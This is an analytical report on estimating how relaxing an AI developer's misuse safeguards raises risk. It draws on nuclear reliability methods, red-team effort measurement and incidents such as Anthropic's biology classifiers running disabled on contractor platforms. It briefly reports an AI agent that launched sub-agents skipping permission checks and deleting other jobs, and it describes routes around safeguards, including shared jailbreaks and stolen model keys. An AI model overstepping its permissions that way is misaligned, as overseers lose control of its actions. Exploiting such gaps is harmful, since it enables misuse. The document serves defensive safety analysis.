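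A real deployment probably has some safeguards that an attacker must pass one after another, which tend to make the true total risk higher than the sum of the separate estimates, and some alternative routes for the same attacker, which tend to make it lower. The developer can't assume that these two errors cancel out.

### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers also have standard measures of how much each safeguard matters. These come from probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies the combinations of failures that could cause an accident and estimates how often each would occur. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) introduced two of these measures. Risk reduction worth identifies the improvements that would reduce risk most. Risk achievement worth identifies the features that are most important to keep working, so it is more relevant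 to a developer considering removing a safeguard.

Risk achievement worth is the risk if a feature fails completely, divided by the current risk. In the example, losing the launch classifier would raise successful attacks from 5 to 50, so its risk achievement worth is 10. The value is 5 for refusals and 4 for monitoring. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that the measure can't exceed 1 divided by the feature's failure probability. All three safeguards are at that maximum because an attack must get past all of them to succeed.

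The ratio can be misleading after a series of relaxations. Once the developer has made all three changes, the classifier passes 0.3 of what reaches it, and its risk achievement worth falls from 10 to about 3.3, which makes it look less important. But losing it would now raise the total from 120 to 400 attacks a year, an increase of 280, compared with 45 at launch. If a developer ranked safeguards by this ratio, each one it loosened would look like a better candidate for further loosening. Vesely and colleagues also defined the measure as a difference, which avoids this problem.

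Importance measures can also reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in total risk. Suppose the developer removes monitoring and compensates by improving the classifier until it passes only 0.025 of attacks. Total risk returns to 5, but a complete failure of the classifier would now allow 200 successful attacks a year, up from 50 at launch. Vrbanić and colleagues describe the same effect in a system with a single safety feature that fails 10% of the time. Improving the feature until it fails 5% of the time halves the risk but doubles the feature's risk achievement worth, from 10 to 20. Adding a second feature that fails half the time also halves the risk but leaves the first feature's worth at 10.

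Both measures usually apply to one component at a time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, warns that a group of components may be important even if no single component in it is. Suppose a developer runs two classifiers that miss exactly the same 10% of attacks. Removing either one alone leaves the risk unchanged, so each has a risk achievement worth of 1, the lowest possible, but removing both makes the risk ten times higher.

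Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip calculate the joint importance of a group of components as the chance that the system's status changes if every working component in the group breaks. They note that this figure would interest a saboteur, and it is also relevant to anyone reviewing a series of relaxations. In the 1,000-attempt example, losing monitoring alone adds 15 attacks and losing the launch classifier alone adds 45, but losing both adds 195.

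The NRC says that group importance has no widely accepted definition, and that plants ranking components individually should account for the effect of changing a whole category at once. It prefers that they recalculate the risk itself where possible. The advisory committee also favors direct estimates, partly because plants use different cutoffs for a "high" ranking and nobody knows how those cutoffs relate to the frequency of reactor core damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of reliability engineering and related methods in frontier AI as "comparatively limited". The case for importance measures in AI rests mainly on arithmetic and nuclear practice.

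### Common-cause failure

Multiplying pass-through rates assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but in a common-cause failure, one event disables several at once. The NRC's examples include faulty installation, human error, poor maintenance and extreme conditions around the plant.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together. AI safeguards can also fail together, for instance when they rely on the same underlying model and share its blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this danger in software development.

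Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip mention that one can model this by treating the common cause as an additional component and reducing the other failure rates to match. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 attempts use a jailbreak that gets past refusals, the classifier and monitoring, so those 10 attempts always succeed. The three safeguards still have overall pass-through rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25, so they must do slightly better against the other 990 attempts, of which about 4 succeed. The total at launch is therefore about 14, not 5. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because the individual rates haven't changed.

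After all three relaxations, the total is about 124, close to the earlier figure of 120. But the increase is now about ninefold, compared with 24-fold in the independent case. Assuming independence made the launch look much safer than it was and exaggerated the relative effect of the relaxations.

Multiplying ratios also stops working. If the developer tests each relaxation separately on the complete launch system, risk rises by about 92% without monitoring, 66% with the looser classifier and 31% with looser refusals. Compounding those increases predicts about 59 successful attacks, less than half the true number. To get the total right, the developer has to test the combination it plans to run.

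A change can create a common cause of failure without weakening any individual safeguard. A developer might save money by replacing two different classifiers with two copies of one model. Each copy could do as well in tests as the classifier it replaced, but a prompt that gets past one will probably get past the other. The NRC asks plants whether a proposed change introduces a new common cause, makes an existing one more likely, or weakens a defense against it. It also treats diversity, such as equipment from different manufacturers or based on different physical principles, as a protection worth keeping.

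### What else to update

The NRC wants a plant's risk analysis to match the plant as it currently exists and operates. An AI developer likewise has to include in its analysis temporary arrangements, exemptions customers are actually using, and any accidental gaps it has found. It also has to update the other numbers in the analysis, because they can change even when the safeguards don't.

Suppose that, after the three relaxations, the number of users doubles and attempts rise to 2,000. Attackers find better prompts, which raises the classifier's pass-through rate from 0.3 to 0.4. The developer adds an identity check that stops half of the remaining attempts. The number of successful attacks is now 2,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 160. If the model has also become more capable and each success does 50% more harm, the total harm equals that of 240 successes at launch.

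Model capability affects both the number of successful attempts and the harm from each one. Some attempts get past every safeguard but fail because the model can't do what the attacker wants, and a more capable model makes some of those succeed.

Adding up the measured increases gives the correct total only if each relaxation starts from the total at which the last one ended. Growth in the number of users can break this condition. Suppose the developer removes monitoring, raising the total from 5 to 20, and the number of users then doubles before the next relaxation. The total is now 40, but no approval document records the extra 20. If the other two relaxations follow, with measured increases of 80 and 120, adding all three increases to the original 5 gives 220, while the true total is 240.

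Relaxing safeguards can bring back attackers who had given up, and exempting some accounts can draw attackers to them. Suppose that, with the launch safeguards, 50 of the 1,000 attempts come from accounts with no classifier. About 7 attacks then succeed in total. If attackers buy or steal more of those accounts and 150 attempts come through them, the total rises to about 12. A test that uses only attacks from before the relaxation will miss this increase.

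The calculation should also include new safeguards, but the total can look good even when the risk from common events has grown. When plants bundle several changes, the NRC says they should not offset increased risk from more likely events with improvements that only help in unlikely ones. For an AI developer, a new safeguard against a rare kind of biological misuse might offset, in the total, the risk added by a relaxation that makes common cyberattacks easier, but it would not help the victims of those attacks.

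When a plant proposes a change, its risk model should ideally already include every earlier one. If it doesn't, the NRC expects the plant to submit the calculated effect of each change it has requested but not yet added to the model, along with any qualitative arguments and compensating measures. The NRC acknowledges that some combined effects are hard to model, and it also recommends tracking changes in risk that nobody can quantify. Reduced logging could cause such a change for an AI developer, because the missing records might have shown how many attacks succeeded.

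## Estimating the risk of an AI deployment under a given set of safeguards

The formula N × P(S) × H is easy to use once its inputs are known, but nobody has them ready for a real deployment. A single pass-through rate is also too crude for determined attackers, who can try again after a refusal. Safeguards work against these attackers mainly by making attacks take longer.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues, turns that time into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its assistant, with safeguards, adds less expected harm than a threshold, T. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK's AI Security Institute presents the work as one way to connect safeguard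 tests with deployment decisions.

The estimate covers only "novices", people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice's work counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The formulas cover attempts to make a dangerous pathogen, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant couldn't add comparable risk in some other way. That argument may be hard to make because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

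### Risk with no assistant, and with no safeguards

The developer starts with a world in which it never releases the assistant. Experts on the threat estimate how many attempts novices would make in a year, how long they would keep going, and how much damage a success would do. They also draw a "time-cost curve", which shows how the chance of success grows with the time a novice invests. The risk is then

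R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attempts last. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts, so this is the earlier formula with a more detailed middle term. (For the case with no assistant, the published formula contains the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This is evidently a misprint, because the definitions call for the other curve.)

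Next, the developer repeats the calculation for a version of the assistant that answers every request. Only p(t) changes, rising faster because novices get help. The experts base the new curve on tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. Controlled trials would be better evidence. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should routinely measure how much more harm a person could do with a model than with conventional tools, which is the gap between these two curves. But controlled trials are expensive, and their results apply to one model and go out of date quickly.

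### Measuring the effort that safeguards demand

The third step is the safeguard evaluation. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole path to the harm, and the developer keeps these requests from the staff who build the safeguards. A red team, a group of people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each team member that shows how many requests they got answered in a given number of hours.

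Some safeguards, such as account bans, are easier to test separately. If the developer kept banning its own testers, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts. So it tells them when they would have been banned, lets them continue, and adds the time needed to replace the account to their total. A second red team measures that replacement time, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use.

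The test also has to account for the developer repairing its safeguards. In the example, the developer retrains them every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. A tester who finds a gap could get the whole set of requests answered in an afternoon, but a real novice could use only a few answers a day and might find the gap closed the next morning. The experts in the example judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer also repairs the safeguards after every three successful requests.

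Scoring the answers may be hard, especially if the developer automates it. Blocked requests are easy to count, but a partial answer can still contain useful information. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested AI judges from three model families on answers to biology questions. After 7,200 judgments, none of the judges had met the standards of accuracy and consistency that Mahato had set in advance.

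### From effort to risk

The developer combines the testers' curves into one function, E(r), which is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice with an unsafeguarded assistant makes Q requests a day. After r requests, r/Q days have passed. With safeguards, reaching the same point takes E(r) longer, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre is the success curve without safeguards and p_post is the curve with them. The safeguards stretch the curve to the right. People still give up when they would have given up anyway, but by then they have made less progress.

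In an invented example, novices make 100 attempts a year, of which 80 last three months and 20 last six. With an unsafeguarded assistant, the chance of success is 0.3% after one month and grows with the square of the time spent, reaching 2.7% after three months and 10.8% after six. About 4.3 attempts a year succeed. With no assistant, the chances are a twentieth as high, and about 0.22 attempts a year succeed.

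Now suppose the safeguards add two days to every day of useful work novices do. Three months of effort then achieve what one month did before, and six months achieve what two did. The chances of success fall to 0.3% and 1.2%, and about 0.48 attempts succeed a year. Clymer and colleagues compare T with the uplift, which is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, or about 0.26 successes a year here. Uplift is a marginal risk, meaning a difference from a chosen alternative. The total risk in this example is 0.48 successes a year.

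| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts a year | Expert estimate |
| f(t) | How long attempts last | Expert estimate |
| D | Expected damage per success | Expert estimate |
| p_none(t) | Success curve with no assistant | Expert estimate |
| p_pre(t) | Success curve with an unsafeguarded assistant | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
| Q | Requests per day | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
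| E(r) | Extra time needed to get past safeguards | Red-team tests, extrapolated |

Six of the seven inputs are therefore expert judgments, two of them informed by tests. The seventh, E(r), comes mostly from measurement and is the input that relaxing safeguards changes most directly. The model is thus better suited to comparing sets of safeguards than to establishing how dangerous a deployment is under any one set.

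The developer also has to choose T. Real developers have published little that would help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework at the time a score of 10% for numerical thresholds on deployment safeguards, because the framework mentioned the idea of a high detection rate but contained no figures.

### Keeping the estimate current

An estimate made before launch won't stay accurate for long, because many more people look for gaps after release. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps the red team working throughout the deployment and pays outsiders for reporting gaps. If the estimate is on course to exceed T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

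Clymer and colleagues call the one-month grace period arbitrary, but they show how a developer could check whether it is short enough. They simulate many deployments in which novices begin their attempts at random times and all the safeguards fail completely at a chosen moment. Risk then rises gradually, because people who are partway through an attempt still have work to do. In the example they present, risk takes three months to pass the threshold T, so a developer that restricts access within one month stays below it.

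The three-month figure depends on the invented inputs and on the optimistic assumption that news of the failure doesn't lead more people to try. The method also works only if attacks are slow. If someone could cause large-scale harm within days of the failure, a month would be far too long, and the paper leaves such cases open. Some cyberattacks are probably that fast, and many of the relaxations of 2026 concerned cybersecurity.

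### Rerunning the model for a proposed relaxation

The safety case doesn't cover relaxing safeguards step by step. One of its main claims is that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards, so any relaxation makes that claim false, and the argument has to be reassessed. But the same model can estimate the risk under weaker safeguards without new mathematics.

The developer first builds a test system with every earlier relaxation and the proposed one switched on. The red team uses current methods to produce a new E(r) for this system. The red-team results from launch are no longer a cautious estimate, because the testers faced stronger safeguards than attackers now would. If the developer has changed its identity checks, it also has to repeat the separate test of account bans. If the model has become more capable, the experts have to redraw p_pre too.

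There should be a separate curve for customers exempt from some safeguards, because a novice who obtains one of their accounts faces only the remaining safeguards. The time needed to obtain the account counts toward E(r).

Suppose the developer in the invented example sets T at one extra success a year and makes a series of relaxations, each saving attackers half a day per day of useful work.

| Extra time per day of useful work | Successes a year | Rise in successes | Uplift |
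|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (launch) | 0.48 | – | 0.26 |
| 1.5 days | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 1 day | 1.08 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 days | 1.92 | 0.84 | 1.70 |

The first two relaxations pass and the third fails. The third saves attackers no more time than the first, yet it adds four times as many successes. Half a day is a larger share of the time that remains, and in this example the chance of success rises faster than the time invested. A reviewer who looked only at hours saved would have treated the three steps as equal. (Real relaxations may not save fixed amounts of time, since safeguards interact.)

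The developer also needs to recheck the grace period. Someone three months into an attempt has done one month's worth of useful work under the launch safeguards, but a month and a half's worth after two relaxations. If all safeguards then fail, their chance of success one month later is 1.2% in the first case and 1.9% in the second. After two relaxations, the deployment also starts closer to the limit, since uplift has to rise only 16% to reach T, compared with nearly fourfold from its launch level. A series of changes can therefore stay below T while using up most of the time the developer was counting on to respond. Reduced logging would make this worse, because the developer might take longer to notice the failure.

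Testing safeguards only in combination doesn't show how much each one contributes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains that developers test safeguards individually to find specific weaknesses and together to learn how the system behaves in realistic conditions. Mahato placed extra controls around commercial models and measured how much more often the system intervened on worrying biology requests than on matching harmless ones. Two of six setups met the target, but the combined result alone didn't reveal that this was due to the model's own refusals rather than the added controls. The refusals accounted for a gap of 55.3 percentage points, and the controls changed it by −4.3 points in one of these setups and 0.0 in the other.

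The experiment couldn't show how the controls would have handled the requests that the model refused, because those requests never reached them. The result therefore doesn't mean the controls are useless, and the same is true of the classifiers in OpenAI's Daybreak figures. A developer that wants to drop refusals has to test the controls without refusals.

### The unknown number of attackers

Nobody knows how many people would try to make a pathogen, and the estimated risk is proportional to that number. Experts disagree most about this kind of input. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs to one of them in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Their estimates of how many attackers there would be, how often each would attack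 and how much damage they would do varied far more than their estimates of the chance of success. The spread also widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The researchers recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Expert review catches some errors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities, three of which the researchers had secretly falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and covers only probabilities, which are the easier inputs to check.

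*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same study, the experts' estimates fell almost back to 0.3% when they assumed a set of protections that included both safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Because the experts assumed these protections together, the drop doesn't measure how much risk would return if a developer relaxed only its own safeguards.

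Subject expertise may not be the best qualification for making these estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts of a laboratory trial with its results. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs, and the forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future trial found that AI improved people's performance fivefold.

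Clymer and colleagues describe their own model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none and that a developer can choose pessimistic values where it doesn't know the true ones. They also acknowledge that if every input is a worst case, the model will keep raising false alarms and burden the developer needlessly. Over a series of relaxations, I think there is a further danger that staff who have seen several false alarms will be tempted to replace a pessimistic input with a milder one just when the next change would exceed the limit.

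### Red teams and real attackers

The people who test safeguards differ from the people who would misuse the model. Clymer and colleagues try to ensure that every difference makes the test overstate the risk rather than understate it. The developer hires testers for their skill at getting past safeguards, so on average they are more competent than a novice. It gives them at least the resources and information a novice would have, and lets them start with whichever requests are easiest. It pays bonuses for success, replaces testers who do much worse than the rest, and gives none of them shares in the company, since a shareholder might want the launch to go ahead.

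These measures help against individual novices, but a few dozen testers can't search as widely as the public. Continuous testing and rewards for outsiders only partly solve that problem. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that results from red teams and human trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get, and that decision-makers often rely on a study without understanding when its assumptions fail. If a developer tests the launch safeguards with one team and the relaxed safeguards with a weaker one, the relaxation will look safer than it is.

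The safety case also depends on many separate claims about the testers, the requests and the model. Murray and colleagues point out that confidence in the overall conclusion requires very high confidence in each claim. If ten independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

### Whether effort deters

The model treats time as the only thing that safeguards change. It assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that people give up after the same total time however hard the safeguards are to get past. Little evidence supports either assumption. A laboratory trial of what volunteers achieve in eight weeks can't show how long a malicious person would persist.

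An estimate that assumes a fixed number of attempts misses the attackers who return when safeguards are relaxed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although a higher chance would probably attract more attackers. In the invented example, the second relaxation leaves uplift at 0.86, below the limit of 1. If it also raises the number of attempts from 100 to 150, successes rise to 1.62 a year and uplift rises to 1.40, which exceeds the limit.

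The model also leaves out the fear of getting caught. In the safety case, staff report the most serious users to the authorities, but the model counts account bans only as lost time. Suppose a developer cuts back its logs, and the red team still needs almost as many hours as before. The model will show almost no increase in risk, even if the logs had kept some people from trying.

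## When the baseline risk is uncertain

A developer can know exactly how much a relaxation multiplies the risk without knowing whether the resulting risk is tolerable. If the launch safeguards would let through one catastrophe every 100,000 years, doubling that rate hardly matters, but if they would let through one every 100 years, doubling it adds another catastrophe each century.

The developer may be wrong about the baseline (the risk at launch), how much a relaxation changes that risk, or whether a safeguard is running. Red-team tests mostly help estimate the effect of a relaxation. They reveal little about the baseline, and they can miss that a safeguard that works in the test system is switched off elsewhere.

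### A known ratio with an unknown baseline

If the baseline risk is B and relaxations multiply it by k, the total risk becomes k × B, an increase of (k − 1) × B. When the risk doubles, the increase equals B, so a developer that doesn't know B can't tell how much risk it has added.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe at launch is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and that the developer then relaxes its safeguards three times, doubling the risk each time. The table gives the yearly chances per 10,000.

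| Baseline | At launch | After three doublings | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| High | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Mean of the three | 3.7 | 29.6 | 25.9 |

The mean risk at launch is nearly four times the median, and 90% of it comes from the high case. A developer that plans around the middle case because it looks like the best guess will underestimate the expected harm almost fourfold, both before and after the relaxations. If its limit on total risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, it can double the risk six times in the low case, three times in the middle case and not at all in the high case.

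Making more relaxations doesn't reduce uncertainty about the baseline. When a developer measures 20 steps separately, random errors in the measured ratios partly cancel. If each ratio is typically off by 10%, their product will typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. An error in the baseline never cancels, because each total is the baseline multiplied by the measured ratios. If the launch estimate is ten times too low, the estimated total will be ten times too low after every relaxation, even if the ratios are correct.

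The errors in the ratios can also all be in the same direction, for example because the red team lacks a skill that real attackers have. If each step raises the risk by 15% but the team measures 10%, the true risk after 20 steps is 2.4 times the estimate, and the gap grows with each further step.

Real estimates can span more than the hundredfold range in the example. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rates the catastrophic risks from the company's models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its estimate for novel biological and chemical weapons. The estimate gives each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of trying to make such a weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. The overall chance of a catastrophe ranges from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three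 ranges gives these figures if there are ten threat actors.

The high end of the range is 400 times the low end, although no single input varies by more than a factor of ten. If both ends were equally likely, the mean would be about 1 in 100, and the low end would contribute almost nothing to it. thezvi thinks even the high end is too low, partly because the chance of use seems implausibly small given the history of accidents.

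### Why quiet years prove little

If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of 0.01 a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%, compared with 82% at a rate of 0.02. A developer should therefore expect ten years without a catastrophe at either rate, and observing them favors the lower rate by only 1.1 to 1.

A developer would need about 300 years without an event to show with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below 0.01, because a rate of 0.01 would produce 300 event-free years only 5% of the time (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). More generally, after n years without an event, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten event-free years therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 event-free years.

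A developer can instead assign probabilities to several possible baselines and update them after each quiet year, but quiet years change them very little. In the three-case example, ten quiet years under the launch safeguards lower the probability of the high case from 33.3% to 33.1%, and the mean from 3.70 to 3.68 in 10,000. Even a thousand quiet years would leave the mean at more than half its original value. A single catastrophe in the first year would raise the probability of the high case to 90%. A developer can therefore learn of a high baseline much faster than it can confirm a low one, but only after a catastrophe has happened.

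Relaxations make the incident record even less useful because they change the incident rate. Three incident-free years under the launch safeguards and one under the current safeguards don't provide four years of evidence about the current ones. The model and the attackers have probably changed too.

A period without incidents is much better evidence of low risk when the incidents would be frequent and easy to see. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, used such evidence in its review of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Many users would presumably have noticed if it could.

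In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It said that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy no longer distinguished between strong models, so the section relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees could have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%.

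Five participants initially chose a higher answer. When Anthropic contacted them, four changed their answers or clarified that they thought the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR expected the company to correct this. METR also recommended adding an answer option such as "below 1%", and objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

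The review is limited because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic removed nothing, and because METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. But the survey is a useful warning about baselines. METR considered "very low" the right label for the starting risk, but a developer that multiplied the effect of its relaxations by that risk would have had almost no evidence for the number it used.

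### Near misses and flagged requests

Since catastrophes are too rare to count, a developer might count something more common. A near miss is an incident in which some safeguards failed but serious harm didn't follow. The connection between the two is

rate of catastrophes = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Near misses happen often enough to be informative, but their count is better for detecting a change in risk than for estimating its level. A rise from 40 one year to 80 the next is unlikely to be due to chance. To estimate the level, the developer still has to guess how often a near miss would become a catastrophe. If the answer lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, then 40 near misses a year imply a yearly risk of anything from 1 in 25 to 1 in 2,500.

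A count of past incidents also depends on people noticing them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging or monitoring that employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had done something less conspicuous, the incident might never have been counted.

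Requests that classifiers flag as suspicious are even easier to count, but they are hard to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in one 30-day period. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the people involved intended harm. Those in its published case studies were working scientists, though some had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. At that pace, there would be about 420 such efforts a year. If 1% were malicious, there would be about 4 serious attempts a year; if 10% were, there would be 42. Neither figure includes efforts the company missed.

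Sampling can also hide many incidents. Anthropic checks some categories of its internal traffic thoroughly, but ai.rud.is reports that an automated monitor reads only 0.2% of one broad category, in which models use software tools. If 100 incidents each left a single trace in that traffic, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one trace.

The biggest problem for staged relaxation is that loosening a safeguard can reduce the number of flags. Suppose 100 dangerous requests get past a model's refusals, and the classifier flags and blocks 90 of them. If the developer raises the classifier's threshold and it then blocks only 70, flags fall by 22%, which looks like an improvement, but the number of dangerous requests that succeed triples from 10 to 30. With the classifier switched off, there would be no flags and all 100 requests would succeed.

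### Anthropic's missing biology classifiers

Anthropic had this kind of gap for eleven months. In May 2025, it first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people hired by outside vendors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details from the Risk Report that Anthropic published on August 14.

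About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that its safeguards target. Before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The February report had listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of Anthropic's protections.

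The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious request reached a reviewer. Because there were no flags to check, Anthropic had to go back to the conversations themselves to learn what had happened.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms in those months for harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the deliberate tests. They found a handful of conversations that might have served good or bad ends, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have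 raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, in its view, serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction.

This is better evidence than eleven months without an attack, because it concerns what people tried to do. If the review would have caught every serious misuser, finding none among 50,000 people puts the 95% upper limit on their share at roughly 6 in 100,000, by the rule of three. If it would have caught only half of them, the limit is 12 in 100,000. Both figures apply to contractors who presumably didn't know the classifiers were off, and attackers who look for a gap may behave differently. Anthropic could do the review only because it had kept the transcripts. A developer that has stopped retaining data for some customers can't check their past traffic this way.

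Anthropic also revised its February rating of the risk that its models would help people make known types of chemical or biological weapon. It raised the rating from "very low but not negligible" to "low" because, it now says, the original assessment did not consider the human feedback platforms. The baseline was therefore wrong when Anthropic published it. Nobody had approved running the platforms without classifiers, so the difference did not come from a relaxation in the ordinary sense. The labels have no strict numerical definition, as thezvi points out, so nobody can work out how many doublings separate "very low" from "low".

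A small gap in a safeguard's coverage can matter a lot when the safeguard is otherwise good. Let p be the share of checked attempts that a classifier misses, and q the share of all attempts that never reach it. The real pass-through rate is q + (1 − q) × p. If the classifier misses 1% of what it checks and 2% of attempts bypass it, the real rate is about 3%, three times the rate measured in tests of the classifier. If it misses 30%, the same gap raises the rate only to about 31%. Outsiders can't calculate the real rate for Anthropic, because q is a share of harmful attempts and the company has reported only the amount of ordinary traffic.

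Anthropic says the gap's discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". There was another such issue on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, the company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. thezvi concludes that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a way around them, which is a different problem from a jailbreak.

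A developer can look for such gaps by regularly sending harmful test requests through every route to the model. This tests only the routes the developer has listed, and Anthropic's February assessment had overlooked the feedback platforms. Comparing the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the classifiers checked would probably be more reliable, because a shortfall can show up even when the unchecked route isn't on the list. Anthropic has extended its monitoring of internal use and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

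A deliberate relaxation is easier to examine because the developer knows there is a change to test. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it consulted experts inside and outside the company and tested the new version before using it. Such tests can still give a wrong estimate of how much the change matters.

### Deciding without a reliable baseline

Suppose the developer in the three-case example limits its total risk to 1 in 1,000 a year, or 10 in 10,000. Each planned relaxation doubles the risk. The number of relaxations it can make depends on how it handles uncertainty about the baseline. The last three columns show the total risk per 10,000 after those relaxations, for each possible baseline.

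| Rule | Doublings allowed | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate must respect the limit | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Mean must respect the limit | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Mean may rise by at most 5 in 10,000 over launch | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Total may be at most 4 times the launch risk | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| Wait for better evidence | 0 for now | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

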